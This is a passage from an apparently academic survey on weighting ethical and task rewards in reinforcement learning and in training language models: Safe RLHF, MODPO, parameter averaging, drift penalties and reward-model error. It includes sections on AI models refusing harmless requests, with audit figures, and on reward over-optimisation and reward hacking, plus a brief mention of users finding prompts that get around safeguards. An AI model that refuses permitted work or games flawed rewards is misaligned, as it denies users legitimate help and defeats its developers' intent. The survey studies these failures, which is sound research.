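| Ethical embedding | The environment's designer; the agent only has to maximise its reward | Ethical reward and, for the exact method, a model of the environment | Every optimal policy is ethical-optimal, in a finite environment that has an ethical policy | Exact weights up to about a million states, trial and error beyond that |
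| Ranked learning | Whoever builds the agent | Ethical reward, ranking, tolerance | Convergence to the ranked optimum in finite environments, with a small enough tolerance | Neural versions, with weaker guarantees |
| Constraints | Whoever trains the agent | Ethical reward and an attainable limit | An optimal solution meets the limit on average | Neural versions, with weaker guarantees |
| Reasoner with penalties | As for the weight or ranking that uses the penalties | Norms, exceptions, and rules for reading facts from states | Violations match the written norms, if the facts are right | Fast reasoning, but more rules to write |
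| Shield | Whoever controls which actions take effect | The same as for a reasoner | No forbidden action while a permitted one exists, if the facts are right | Large environments, if the agent trains with the shield |

Ranking or constraints are usually more practical for a company that trains its own agent, and the embedding is more useful for agents that third parties supply. A shield works for third-party agents too if the environment can block actions, as in the junction experiment, and it protects people while the agent is still learning. But it only prevents wrongs that the reasoner can recognise one step ahead, and it does not encourage an agent to do good deeds that no norm requires. A designer who wants both could use a shield to enforce prohibitions and an ethical weight to reward praiseworthy actions.

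## Training language models on several rewards

A designer can write an ethical reward by hand for a robot that moves garbage. Developers of language models usually learn their rewards from human judgements instead, because nobody can list all the sentences that make an answer helpful or harmful. If they learn more than one reward, they also have to decide how to combine them.

### Reinforcement learning from human feedback

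A language model writes its answer one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. *Which Preferences to Train On?* (2026) treats this as an MDP in which the state is the prompt plus the text so far and the action is the next token. Reinforcement learning from human feedback, or RLHF, starts from a model that can already follow instructions and has three steps:

1. People compare two answers to the same prompt and choose the better one.
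2. A second neural network, the reward model, learns to give each answer a score R that predicts these choices.
3. The developer trains the language model to write answers with high scores, usually with PPO.

The second step assumes that people prefer answer A to answer B with probability

σ(R(A) − R(B)), where σ(x) = 1/(1 + e^(−x))

so a lead of 1 means that 73% of people would choose A, and a lead of 2 means 88%. Only the difference matters. Adding 5 to the score of every answer would predict the same choices, so the scores have no natural zero.

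In the third step, the model maximises the average of

R(y) − β·log(π(y)/π_ref(y))

where y is an answer, π(y) is the probability that the model gives it, and π_ref(y) is the probability under a frozen copy from before this step, the reference model. The second term is a penalty for drifting away from the reference. With β = 0.1, an answer that has become ten times as likely loses 0.1 × ln 10, or 0.23. As Zhou, Liu and colleagues (2023) explain in *Beyond One-Preference-Fits-All Alignment*, the penalty keeps the answers varied and stops the model from chasing high scores until the quality of its text declines.

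The exact solution to this problem has a simple form:

π(y) = π_ref(y)·e^(R(y)/β)/Z

where Z makes the probabilities add up to 1. If the reference model finds two answers equally likely and one scores 0.2 higher, that answer becomes e² = 7.4 times as likely as the other when β is 0.1.

### Why developers split the reward

Suppose someone asks a model how to become a serial killer. A complete, well-organised answer is more helpful than a refusal but also more harmful. A person who has to choose the better response must decide how much weight to give helpfulness and harmlessness, and different people will weigh them differently.

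In *Safe RLHF*, Dai, Pan and colleagues (2023) asked annotators to judge helpfulness and harmlessness separately. The annotators agreed with each other 69% of the time on helpfulness and 67% on safety, compared with 62% when they gave a single overall preference. A model trained on the overall preferences became more helpful, but its harmlessness improved much less than that of a model trained on the separate judgements.

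Another reason is that users want different things. *One Model for All* (2026) points out that ordinary RLHF commits a model to one average preference chosen by the developer, although some users would, for example, give up some helpfulness for brevity. Helpfulness corresponds roughly to the individual reward in the ethical embedding, and harmlessness to the ethical reward, but here both rewards are learned.

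### A fixed weighted sum

The simplest form of multi-objective RLHF replaces R in the training objective with a weighted sum:

w1·R1(y) + w2·R2(y) − β·log(π(y)/π_ref(y))

The weights are normally non-negative and add up to 1, as in *Preference Orchestrator* (2025). The rest of the procedure stays the same, but every new set of weights requires another training run.

Dai and colleagues tested this approach in 2023 with the reward R − ν·C, where R is a helpfulness score, C is a learned harm score, and ν is the weight. They trained models with ν at 0.01, 0.5, 1, 2, 5, 10 and 100. Weights of 0.5 or less and weights of 5 or more improved either helpfulness or harmlessness but worsened the other. Weights of 1 and 2 balanced the two better, but GPT-4 still judged the resulting answers worse than those from the group's own method.

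Developers of deployed models were also balancing rewards by hand at the time. Dai and colleagues cite Llama 2, which Meta released in 2023, as an example. They also note that OpenAI and Anthropic put prompts designed to provoke harmful answers into the RLHF stage, which changes what the model is trained on rather than how its rewards are added.

### Averaging the parameters

Rame, Couairon and colleagues (2023), in *Rewarded soups*, avoid a separate run for each set of weights. They train one copy of a model on each reward and then average the copies' parameters, the numbers inside the network:

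θ = λ1·θ1 + λ2·θ2, with λ1 + λ2 = 1

If a parameter is 0.2 in the first copy and 0.6 in the second, a mixture of 75% of the first and 25% of the second sets it to 0.3. Two training runs therefore give a range of models, and the user can choose among them afterwards.

Averaging the copies' parameters seems to work, even though a network's output is not a linear function of its parameters, because the copies start from the same pre-trained model and stay close to it. Rame and colleagues prove that the method approximately works in a simplified case, and note that it fails for networks trained from scratch.

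They tested averaging on the seven-billion-parameter model LLaMA-7b, which wrote summaries under one reward for completeness and another for factual accuracy. They measured the area between each method's front and an ideal point, so a smaller area is better. On news articles, the averaged models had an area of 0.367 and the models trained on weighted sums had 0.340. On Reddit posts, the figures were 1.176 and 1.186. Averaging was about 8% worse on news articles and 1% better on Reddit posts, and it required far less training.

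The saving grows with the number of rewards. Vamplew and colleagues note that most multi-objective algorithms are efficient only for a few objectives, whereas Schwartz's list of basic values would need ten. They think ideas like parameter averaging might be needed to handle more objectives.

Instead of combining the parameters of several models, one can combine their answers. *Contextual Moral Value Alignment Through Context-Based Aggregation* (2024) fine-tunes a language model five times, each time on the reward for a different moral value. Each reward is the probability, according to a classifier, that an answer respects the value. Another model then learns to combine the five resulting models' answers into one, given a profile of how much each value matters.

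### Direct preference optimisation with several objectives

Direct preference optimisation, or DPO, removes the separate reward model and the reinforcement learning. It turns the formula for the exact solution around, so that the language model's own probabilities imply a reward:

R(y) = β·log(π(y)/π_ref(y)) + β·log Z

When two answers to the same prompt are compared, the term with Z cancels, so the developer can adjust the language model directly until its implied rewards predict people's choices.

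Zhou and colleagues extended this to several rewards in 2023 and called the result MODPO. Let D be the change in log(π/π_ref) from answer B to answer A, where people found A more helpful, and let H be A's lead on a harmlessness score that the developer has learned beforehand. The language model then minimises

−log σ((β·D − w2·H)/w1)

where w1 is the weight on helpfulness and w2 the weight on harmlessness. Suppose that A leads by 1 on helpfulness but trails by 2 on harmlessness, and that both weights are 0.5. The correct combined lead is 0.5 × 1 − 0.5 × 2 = −0.5. With β = 0.1, the exact solution makes D equal to −5, so A becomes about 148 times less likely relative to B than it was in the reference model. The model learns this although the comparisons in this step record only that A was more helpful.

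In theory, MODPO has the same optimal solutions as RLHF with a weighted sum of rewards. On 10,000 examples with separate judgements of helpfulness and harmlessness, it traded the two off at least as well as RLHF, and Zhou and colleagues report that it needed a third of the computing resources. It still produces a separate model for each set of weights.

### One model that takes the weights as input

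Much of the recent work trains a single model that receives the weights along with the prompt. During training, the weights vary, and the model maximises its average weighted return:

average over w of [w1·V1(w) + w2·V2(w)]

where V1(w) and V2(w) are its expected returns when it receives the weights w. Afterwards, a user can change the weights without any retraining.

*Risk-Conditioned Fine-Tuning of Large Language Models* (2026) describes several ways to supply the reward weights to a model. Rewards-in-Context (2024) writes them into the prompt. Conditioned language policies (2024) feed them into the network's attention layers, and Vamplew and colleagues report that this worked for three qualities of a summary. HoE (2025) uses the weights to select and combine small expert modules. The 2026 paper adapts these mechanisms so that a user can set the model's risk aversion.

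An average over weights can hide poor results at the extremes. If a developer draws the harmlessness weight uniformly between 0 and 1, only one training example in a hundred has a weight above 0.99, the range that someone who puts harmlessness first would use. *Which Preferences to Train On?* replaces the usual distribution of weights with an adversarial one.

*One Model for All* distinguishes such controllability from alignment, which it defines as optimising for one preference that stays fixed when people use the model. Letting users choose between brevity and detail is safe, but a user who can set every weight can also set the weight on harmlessness to zero, so a developer would have to limit the weights users can choose.

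### Adjusting the harmlessness weight during training

Safe RLHF, which Dai and colleagues introduced in 2023, sets a limit on harm instead of a weight. The model maximises its average helpfulness score subject to

average of C(y) + d ≤ 0

where C is the learned cost of an answer and the developer chooses d. A limit needs a meaningful zero, which comparisons alone don't provide. People therefore also label each answer as safe or unsafe, checking it against 14 categories of harm, and the cost model learns to give unsafe answers positive costs and safe ones negative costs.

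A Lagrange multiplier λ serves as the weight on harmlessness. The algorithm alternates between training the model and updating the multiplier:

ln λ ← ln λ + α·λ·(average cost + d)

In the first round of training, λ started at 1, α was 0.01 and d was 0, so an average cost of 2 would raise λ by about 2% in one update, and a negative average cost would lower it. The algorithm trains the model on (R − λ·C)/(1 + λ), so at λ = 3 helpfulness has a quarter of the total weight and harmlessness three quarters. Dividing by 1 + λ keeps the drift penalty from weakening relative to the rest of the objective as λ grows.

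Dai and colleagues applied three rounds of this method to Alpaca-7B, a small chat model. Human judges labelled 53.08% of the original model's answers as harmful, compared with 2.45% of the final model's. The final model's helpfulness rating also rose by 364 points on the Elo scale used in chess, which corresponds to winning about 89% of comparisons with the original.

This is a large improvement, but the multiplier was only one of several changes. Before the second and third rounds, the researchers also searched for prompts that still produced harmful answers and added them to the training data. The comparison with fixed weights is less decisive than it looks, because λ becomes a fixed weight if it settles down, and the researchers tested no weights between 1 and 2 or between 2 and 5. An adjustable multiplier may mainly save the developer from searching for the right value.

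The limit also applies only to the average cost of the answers. If one answer in ten has a cost of 9 and the others have a cost of −1, the average is 0 and the model meets the limit of the first round. Dai and colleagues originally aimed for every answer to be harmless, but replaced that aim because it was difficult to enforce with reinforcement learning.

Later methods change different parts of this design. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback with High-Confidence Safety Constraints* (2025) argues that Safe RLHF offers no formal guarantee about how likely the trained model is to meet its limit, and replaces the limit with one that must hold with high confidence. *Certifiable Safe RLHF* (2025) returns to a fixed penalty, while *Safe RLHF-V* (2025) keeps the multiplier and applies it to models that also process images. *Safe Inference-Time Alignment via Lagrangian Reward Augmentation*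 (2026) makes the trade-off while the model generates text, without changing the model's parameters. The same paper also describes RAD, a 2026 method that constrains the distribution of costs instead of their average.

### Explicit moral rewards for language-model agents

The closest match to an ethical MDP is *Moral Alignment for LLM Agents* (Tennant, Hailes and Musolesi, 2024), which uses a handwritten moral reward. Its agent, Google's small language model Gemma2-2b-it, plays the Prisoner's Dilemma over many rounds, with the same payoffs as Leibo and colleagues' version.

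In each round, the model reads the payoffs and the previous moves, then answers with one of two neutral labels, "action1" or "action2", so that it can't simply recall what people have written about the game. Any other answer has a reward of −6. The researchers trained it with PPO for 1,000 episodes under four different rewards. The table shows what it learned against tit-for-tat, a strategy that copies the other player's last move:

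| Training | Reward in each round | What the model learned |
|---|---|---|
| Game | Its own points | To defect |
| Deontological | −3 for defecting after the opponent cooperated, otherwise 0 | To follow the norm almost always, and mostly to cooperate |
| Utilitarian | Both players' points added together | To cooperate |
| Game and deontological | Its own points, with the same penalty of 3 | To avoid breaking the norm, while cooperating and defecting about equally often |

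The reward in the last row is a weighted sum of an individual reward and a normative component, with no evaluative component. If a violation counts as −1, the ethical weight is 3. Defecting always gains exactly 1 point in the current round, so a penalty of 3 outweighs the gain. After the opponent has defected, the norm doesn't apply and the model gains by defecting too, which fits the mixture of moves it learned.

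The first row suggests that the model learned to maximise only its points in the current round. Against tit-for-tat, steady cooperation earns 3 points per round, while steady defection earns 4 in the first round and 1 in each round after that. Cooperation is therefore better for any player with a discount factor above one third.

Tennant and colleagues then tested the models on four other games with new labels for the actions. The model with the deontological reward almost never defected against a cooperator in any of these games. The utilitarian model cooperated almost always, even in a game where this lowered the joint score, so it had learned to cooperate rather than to work out what was best for both players. When the researchers kept the original labels but swapped their meanings, the models' behaviour changed because the models had learned during training what each label meant.

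*MoralReason* (2025) argues that the training and test games are too similar to prove that the moral lesson generalises, and that rewarding only the final move ignores the reasoning behind it. *Pedagogical Games* offers better evidence of generalisation. Its models trained only on numerical games, with no moral language, and took up to 35% fewer harmful actions in unrelated interactive environments. Training on repeated public goods games, in which players contribute to a shared fund, had this effect, but training on two-player games of reciprocity like the Prisoner's Dilemma did not. The difficulty of the games also had to suit the model's abilities.

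Reinforcement learning may not be necessary in simple games. *Aligning Large Language Model Agents with Rational and Moral Preferences* (2025) calculates the best moves for a selfish player and for a moral one, then fine-tunes GPT-4o to imitate them. This requires the designer to know the right move in advance, which is easy with a table of payoffs but not for most tasks people give a language model.

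## Whether the guarantee holds for language models

Tennant and colleagues set their moral penalty by hand, and it happened to be large enough. A developer who replaced such guesses with the ethical embedding would not get its guarantee under standard language model training, because that training also penalises drift from a reference model. Rodriguez-Soto and colleagues prove the guarantee for finite MDPs that have an ethical policy, and using it also requires a correct ethical reward, a way to compute the convex hull and a learner that finds the optimum. Language models meet some of these conditions in principle, but the drift penalty breaks the guarantee even if all of them hold.

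### Finitely many answers, but hardly any ties

A language model with a maximum answer length is a finite MDP. If it chooses from 50,000 tokens and writes up to 1,000 of them, it has about 10^4,699 possible answers to each prompt. Nobody could list them, but the existence proof only requires their number to be finite, so without a drift penalty, some weight would make every optimal policy put harmlessness first.

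Rare prompts don't increase that weight. If one training prompt in a million asks for a poison recipe, a harmful answer's effects on the model's average helpfulness and average harmlessness are both divided by a million, so their ratio stays the same. In the earlier example of the risky shortcut, the weight became large because the agent always gained time but only occasionally broke the norm.

An ethical policy usually exists too, at least for prohibitions, because the model can refuse. (There are exceptions. If somebody has taken an overdose and asks what to do, a refusal may itself do harm.)

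A learned harmlessness score causes more trouble because two answers almost never tie on it. Suppose a user asks how to kill (stop) a Python process. A good answer might score 4 for helpfulness and 2.9 for harmlessness, while a refusal might score −1 and 3.0 on the same measures. Giving harmlessness strict priority selects the refusal, as does any harmlessness weight above 5/0.1 = 50. The theorem still holds, but it guarantees that the model picks the answer with the highest harmlessness score, however small the lead, which few developers want.

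If the reward is pass-or-fail, with 0 for every acceptable answer and −1 for every unacceptable one, all acceptable answers tie again, so the model can choose the most helpful of them. In this respect, the Barcelona group's normative component suits language models better than a learned score does.

### What the drift penalty changes

With two rewards and a drift penalty of strength β, the model maximises the average of

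R0(y) + w·Re(y) − β·ln(π(y)/π_ref(y))

To find the optimum for one prompt, we can differentiate with respect to each probability π(y) and add a constant c that keeps the probabilities summing to 1:

R0(y) + w·Re(y) − β·(ln(π(y)/π_ref(y)) + 1) + c = 0

Solving for π(y) gives

π(y) = π_ref(y)·exp((R0(y) + w·Re(y))/β)/Z

This is the single-reward solution from the previous section with R replaced by R0 + w·Re. *On-Policy Self-Distillation with Sampled Demonstrations Reduces Output Diversity* (2026) includes this proof for a single reward, and Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023) built DPO on the result in *Direct Preference Optimization*.

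An exponential is never zero, so at any finite weight the optimal model can still give every answer that the reference model could give. *Adversarial Training for Process Reward Models* (2025) states this formally for one reward. The ethical embedding differs mainly in that a large enough weight removes violations completely.

Suppose the reference model finds two answers equally likely, and one violates a norm, gaining 1 in task reward and losing 1 in ethical reward compared with the other. The optimal model's odds of giving that answer are exp((1 − w)/β), where w is the ethical weight and β is the strength of the drift penalty. With β = 0.5, the probability of a violation is about 12% at a weight of 2 and 0.03% at a weight of 5. Under the embedding theorem, which has no drift penalty, any weight above 1 would guarantee zero violations.

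The cause is the same as in the quarter-circle example, where each further bit of ethical return required giving up more task return than the last. *Binary Rewards and Reinforcement Learning* (Dymetman, 2026) calculates how far a model must drift to reach a given rate of valid answers. Its formula implies that, when the two answers start out equally likely, reducing the violation rate δ a little further raises the drift penalty by β·ln((1 − δ)/δ) per unit of reduction. That is 4.6β at a rate of 1% and 6.9β at 0.1%, and it grows without limit as δ approaches zero. The existence proof needs the ratio of loss to gain to have a largest value, and here it has none.

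A developer could instead have the model always give its most likely answer. In this example, it would then comply at any weight above 1, as in the original theorem. However, the model would give the same answer every time it received the same prompt, and choosing the most likely token at each step doesn't always produce the most likely complete answer.

### The weight for a tolerated rate

A developer who can't reach zero can choose a tolerated violation rate δ and solve for the weight. Let g be the task gain from a violation, l the ethical loss, and o the reference odds, meaning the reference model's probability of violating divided by its probability of complying. The optimal model stays within the tolerated rate if

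o·exp((g − w·l)/β) ≤ δ/(1 − δ)

which rearranges to

w ≥ [g + β·ln(o·(1 − δ)/δ)]/l

For the two answers above, g, l and o are all 1, and the formula gives these weights:

| Tolerated rate | β = 0.1 | β = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 1.22 | 2.10 |
| 1% | 1.46 | 3.30 |
| 0.1% | 1.69 | 4.45 |
| 0.0001% | 2.38 | 7.91 |

As β approaches 0, every entry approaches 1, which is the threshold without a drift penalty. With β = 0.5, adding 1.15 to the weight cuts the odds of a violation tenfold, so very low violation rates do not require very large weights.

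Dymetman publishes the formula for a single pass-or-fail reward, where g is 0 and l is 1. The version with a task gain is derived by the same algebra but is not a published result. In Dymetman's example, the target is 90% valid answers. With β = 0.5, the weight would need to be 2.2 if 10% of the reference model's answers are valid, 1.1 if half are, and 0 if 90% already are.

The formula also works for many answers if the developer uses worst-case values. The developer picks a set of compliant answers and uses the largest task gain and the smallest ethical loss of any violating answer relative to any answer in the set. The reference odds are then the ratio of the total probability of all violating answers to that of the set.

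These odds depend on the prompt, which matters when users try to get around the model's safeguards. Suppose a user finds a prompt for which the reference model's odds of giving the harmful answer are 999 to 1. At a weight of 5, the optimal model would then violate the norm about 25% of the time instead of 0.03%. Reducing the rate to 0.1% would take a weight of about 7.9. A developer can choose a weight for the worst prompt in a test set, but users may find a worse prompt.

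### Estimating the trade-off without the hull

Nobody can compute the convex hull of an MDP with as many states as a language model's. But a closed formula describes the optimal model for any weight, so a developer can predict the trade-off before training. *One-Shot Safety Alignment for Large Language Models via Optimal Dualization* (2024) uses the formula to compute weights on safety rewards, and *Safe Inference-Time Alignment via Lagrangian Reward Augmentation* does the same without changing the model's parameters.

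The 2026 method draws answers from the reference model, scores each one for helpfulness R and cost C, and weights it by exp((R − λ·C)/β). The weighted average cost over many prompts estimates the average cost of the optimal model for that λ. The paper proves that raising λ never raises this average, which Mayoral-Macau and colleagues only assumed in their search with several agents. Bisection can therefore find the smallest λ that meets a given cost limit.

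For Llama-3.2-3B, a small open model, the search gave λ = 0.6. The researchers then generated several answers to each prompt and kept the one with the highest R − λ·C. Raising λ to 2.0 made the chosen answers less helpful and only marginally less harmful, as scored by two other reward models. GPT-4o-mini's ratings of the answers differed little across all values of λ, including 0. The researchers attribute this to GPT-4o-mini, whose ratings for helpfulness and harmlessness had a correlation of 0.73, compared with 0.13 for the reward models. That may be right, but the results would look the same if a larger λ improved the scores more than the answers.

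As in Safe RLHF, the limit covers only the average cost. It also holds only for prompts like those in the sample. Rare harms are hard to estimate from a sample. If the reference model gives some harmful answer once in 10,000 answers, a sample of 1,000 will probably not include it.

### Training that stops short of the optimum

These formulas describe the finished model only if training reaches the optimum. *Provable Last-Iterate Convergence for Multi-Objective Safe LLM Alignment via Optimistic Primal-Dual* (2026) proves convergence in an idealised setting and illustrates it with a model that has only two possible answers. According to Dymetman, a real network may also be unable to represent the optimal policy, and training may not find the best policy that the network can represent.

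In Dymetman's example, a model generates sequences of three symbols, and a sequence is valid if its first and last symbols match. Nine of the 27 possible sequences are valid. The trained model chooses each symbol based only on the previous one, so it can't directly compare the last symbol with the first. With a reward of 1 for valid sequences and β = 0.2, it put 97% of its probability on the three sequences that repeat a single symbol. With β = 0.1, it put 97% on one of those three. The reference model, restricted to valid sequences, would have put about 49% of its probability on the six valid sequences that mix symbols.

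With only one reward, doubling its weight has the same effect as halving β. A very large ethical weight could therefore push a language model towards a few stock answers, such as the same refusal every time. This inference comes from a tiny model, though, and Dymetman presents the collapse as a qualitative prediction, not a theorem.

### Imperfect reward models

The guarantee assumes that the ethical reward is correct, and of its assumptions this one fails most clearly for language models. Even in small environments, a mistake in a hand-written reward can change the target policy, and the learned reward models used for language models make many mistakes that nobody has listed.

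A larger weight w on harmlessness amplifies the harmlessness model's errors. If that model overrates an answer by an amount e, the optimal model multiplies the answer's probability by an extra exp(w·e/β) before renormalising. With e = 0.5 and β = 0.5, the factor is about 7 at a weight of 2, 148 at a weight of 5 and 22,000 at a weight of 10. A harmful answer that the reference model almost never gives could therefore become common if the harmlessness model overrates it.

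*Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (Gao, Schulman and Hilton, 2022) measured the effect of optimising a language model against an imperfect reward. Human judgements would have been too expensive, so the study used a reward model with six billion parameters instead. This model labelled pairs of answers, and smaller reward models were trained on those labels. The researchers then optimised a language model against the smaller models and scored its answers with the large one. The large model's score, which counted as the true reward, rose at first and later fell, while the smaller models' scores kept rising.

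They measured drift by the KL divergence, which is the average of ln(π(y)/π_ref(y)) over the model's answers. When they picked the best of several sampled answers, the true reward followed the curve

d·(a − b·d)

where d is the square root of the KL divergence, and a and b depend on the reward model. The curve peaks at d = a/(2b) and returns to its starting point at d = a/b. At four times the best KL divergence, the model has therefore lost everything it had gained. A drift penalty didn't improve the true reward at a given amount of drift and acted much like stopping the training early, although Gao and colleagues warn that this may depend on their settings.

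Later studies found over-optimisation in other methods. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) fitted a similar curve to methods such as DPO, which have no separate reward model. According to *Chasing the Tail* (2025), errors about the best answers matter most. If the reward model misranks those answers, results can look acceptable at small drift and then collapse as drift grows. The drift penalty can still be useful. In *Failure Modes of Maximum Entropy RLHF* (2025), training with it remained stable, while a version without a reference model over-optimised severely at one of the model sizes tested. *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models*, a survey from April 2026, describes over-optimisation as persisting across RLHF, DPO and methods that select among sampled answers.

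More human judgements help, but slowly. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, prove that, in a simplified model, M comparisons and a KL divergence of K can raise the true reward by at most an amount that grows like

√(min(K, ln M))

so drift beyond about ln M brings no further benefit and risks over-optimisation. In their experiments, M ranged from 600 to 300,000. By this formula, 500 times as much data only doubles the useful drift, from 6.4 to 12.6, and raises the achievable gain by about 40%. The measured gains followed the predicted curve closely, with an R² of 0.99 for the smallest reward model, compared with 0.57 for a straight line. However, a 70-billion-parameter reward model stood in for people, and the researchers selected or reweighted sampled answers instead of training a model on the reward.

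A large weight on a learned score can easily exceed such a budget. As the weight grows, the optimal model concentrates on the highest-scoring answer, and the KL divergence approaches −ln of that answer's reference probability. For an answer of 100 tokens, each with a probability of one half, this is 69. A pass-or-fail reward causes much less drift because all acceptable answers get the same reward. If half of the reference model's answers are acceptable, removing the others produces a KL divergence of only ln 2, or 0.69. This is a second reason to prefer such a reward, although a large weight can't remove harmful answers that the classifier wrongly passes.

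### Refusing harmless requests

Even a good classifier has doubts about some harmless requests, and a large weight turns these doubts into refusals. Suppose the ethical reward is minus the estimated probability of harm. A user asks a harmless question that merely sounds dangerous, and the classifier gives a 10% probability of harm to answering it and 0% to refusing. Answering earns 1 more in task reward, the reference model answers and refuses equally often, and β is 0.5. The table compares this request with the violation from the earlier example:

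| Weight | Commits the real violation | Refuses the harmless request |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 88% | 12% |
| 2 | 12% | 17% |
| 5 | 0.03% | 27% |
| 10 | about 1 in 66 million | 50% |
| 20 | practically never | 88% |

Beyond a weight of about 5, the model commits almost no violations, and raising the weight further makes it refuse the harmless request more often. These numbers are invented, but *Discern Truth from Falsehood* (2026), the source of the question about killing a Python process, also reports that strengthening safety training to reject more harmful prompts can make a model reject harmless ones that resemble them.

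Al Hasan and Biswas (2026), in *The Refusal-Compliance Tradeoff*, audited 21 open models for both kinds of error. These are some of their results on OR-Bench, a benchmark with many harmless prompts that look unsafe:

| Model | Refuses harmless prompts | Gives unsafe answers to harmful prompts |
|---|---|---|
| Airavata-7B | 40.7% | 11.7% |
| Llama-3-8B | 11.1% | 0.3% |
| Falcon3-7B | 9.5% | 0.0% |
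| Qwen-2.5-7B | 0.8% | 0.2% |
| DeepSeek-R1-7B | 0.3% | 29.7% |

Llama and Falcon look like models with a high weight on harmlessness, and DeepSeek looks like one with a low weight. Qwen and Airavata don't fit this pattern, since Qwen did well on both measures and Airavata did badly on both. Across all 21 models, the two error rates were almost uncorrelated (−0.03). There could still be a trade-off within a single model, because the models differ in their data and training as well as in any weights. But the results suggest that better data or a better reward can help more than changing the weight. Most of these models were also well behind the frontier by the time of the audit.

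Over-refusal can itself be an ethical failure. On a different benchmark, Llama-3.1-8B refused 16.32% of harmless prompts that mentioned Jewish people. A reward for harmlessness alone would not penalize these refusals.

Several studies from 2026 look for causes in the training data. *Deactivating Refusal Triggers* (2026) finds that models learn to associate refusal with harmless wording that happens to occur in harmful prompts. In *Refuse without Refusal*, Kim and Kim (2026) trained models on explanations of why a request is harmful, leaving out the standard refusal phrases. The models refused fewer harmless requests and remained about as safe. But *Revisiting Over-refusal in Safety-aligned Large Language Models* (October 2026) concludes that existing methods still give little insight into why models trained on correct labels refuse harmless requests.

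### What a developer can keep

A developer can use much of the Barcelona approach without its guarantee. With separate rewards, the developer can correct a mistaken harm label without collecting new judgements of helpfulness, or change the weight without changing either reward. The developer can also estimate the trade-off from a few sampled answers before choosing a weight, as in the search for λ. Vamplew and colleagues note that learning a full set of trade-off policies may be impractical for very large models, but averaging the parameters of a few specialised ones takes less computation. A weight can also approximate strict priority, since the odds of a violation fall exponentially as the weight grows. If the reward is right and training comes close to the optimum, a violation rate of 0.01% may be good enough for many purposes.

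A sceptic can reply that none of this depends on the embedding theorem. Dai and colleagues separated helpfulness from harmlessness, and Rame and colleagues mapped trade-offs, without using it. The theorem contributed a guarantee that every optimal policy is ethical. With a drift penalty, this weakens to a small violation rate on each prompt, and the reward must still be specified correctly. Vamplew and colleagues cite studies showing that current ways of specifying rewards often lead to errors. The developer also can't control which prompts people write.

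The sceptic is right about the guarantee, but calculating a sufficient weight is still worthwhile because it shows when a larger weight no longer makes the model safer. In the invented example above, a developer who saw the model refuse the harmless question 27% of the time at a weight of 5 should improve the classifier, since raising the weight would only add refusals. If the classifier put the question's probability of harm at 1% instead of 10%, the model would refuse it about 13% of the time at the same weight, close to the 12% expected with no ethical reward.
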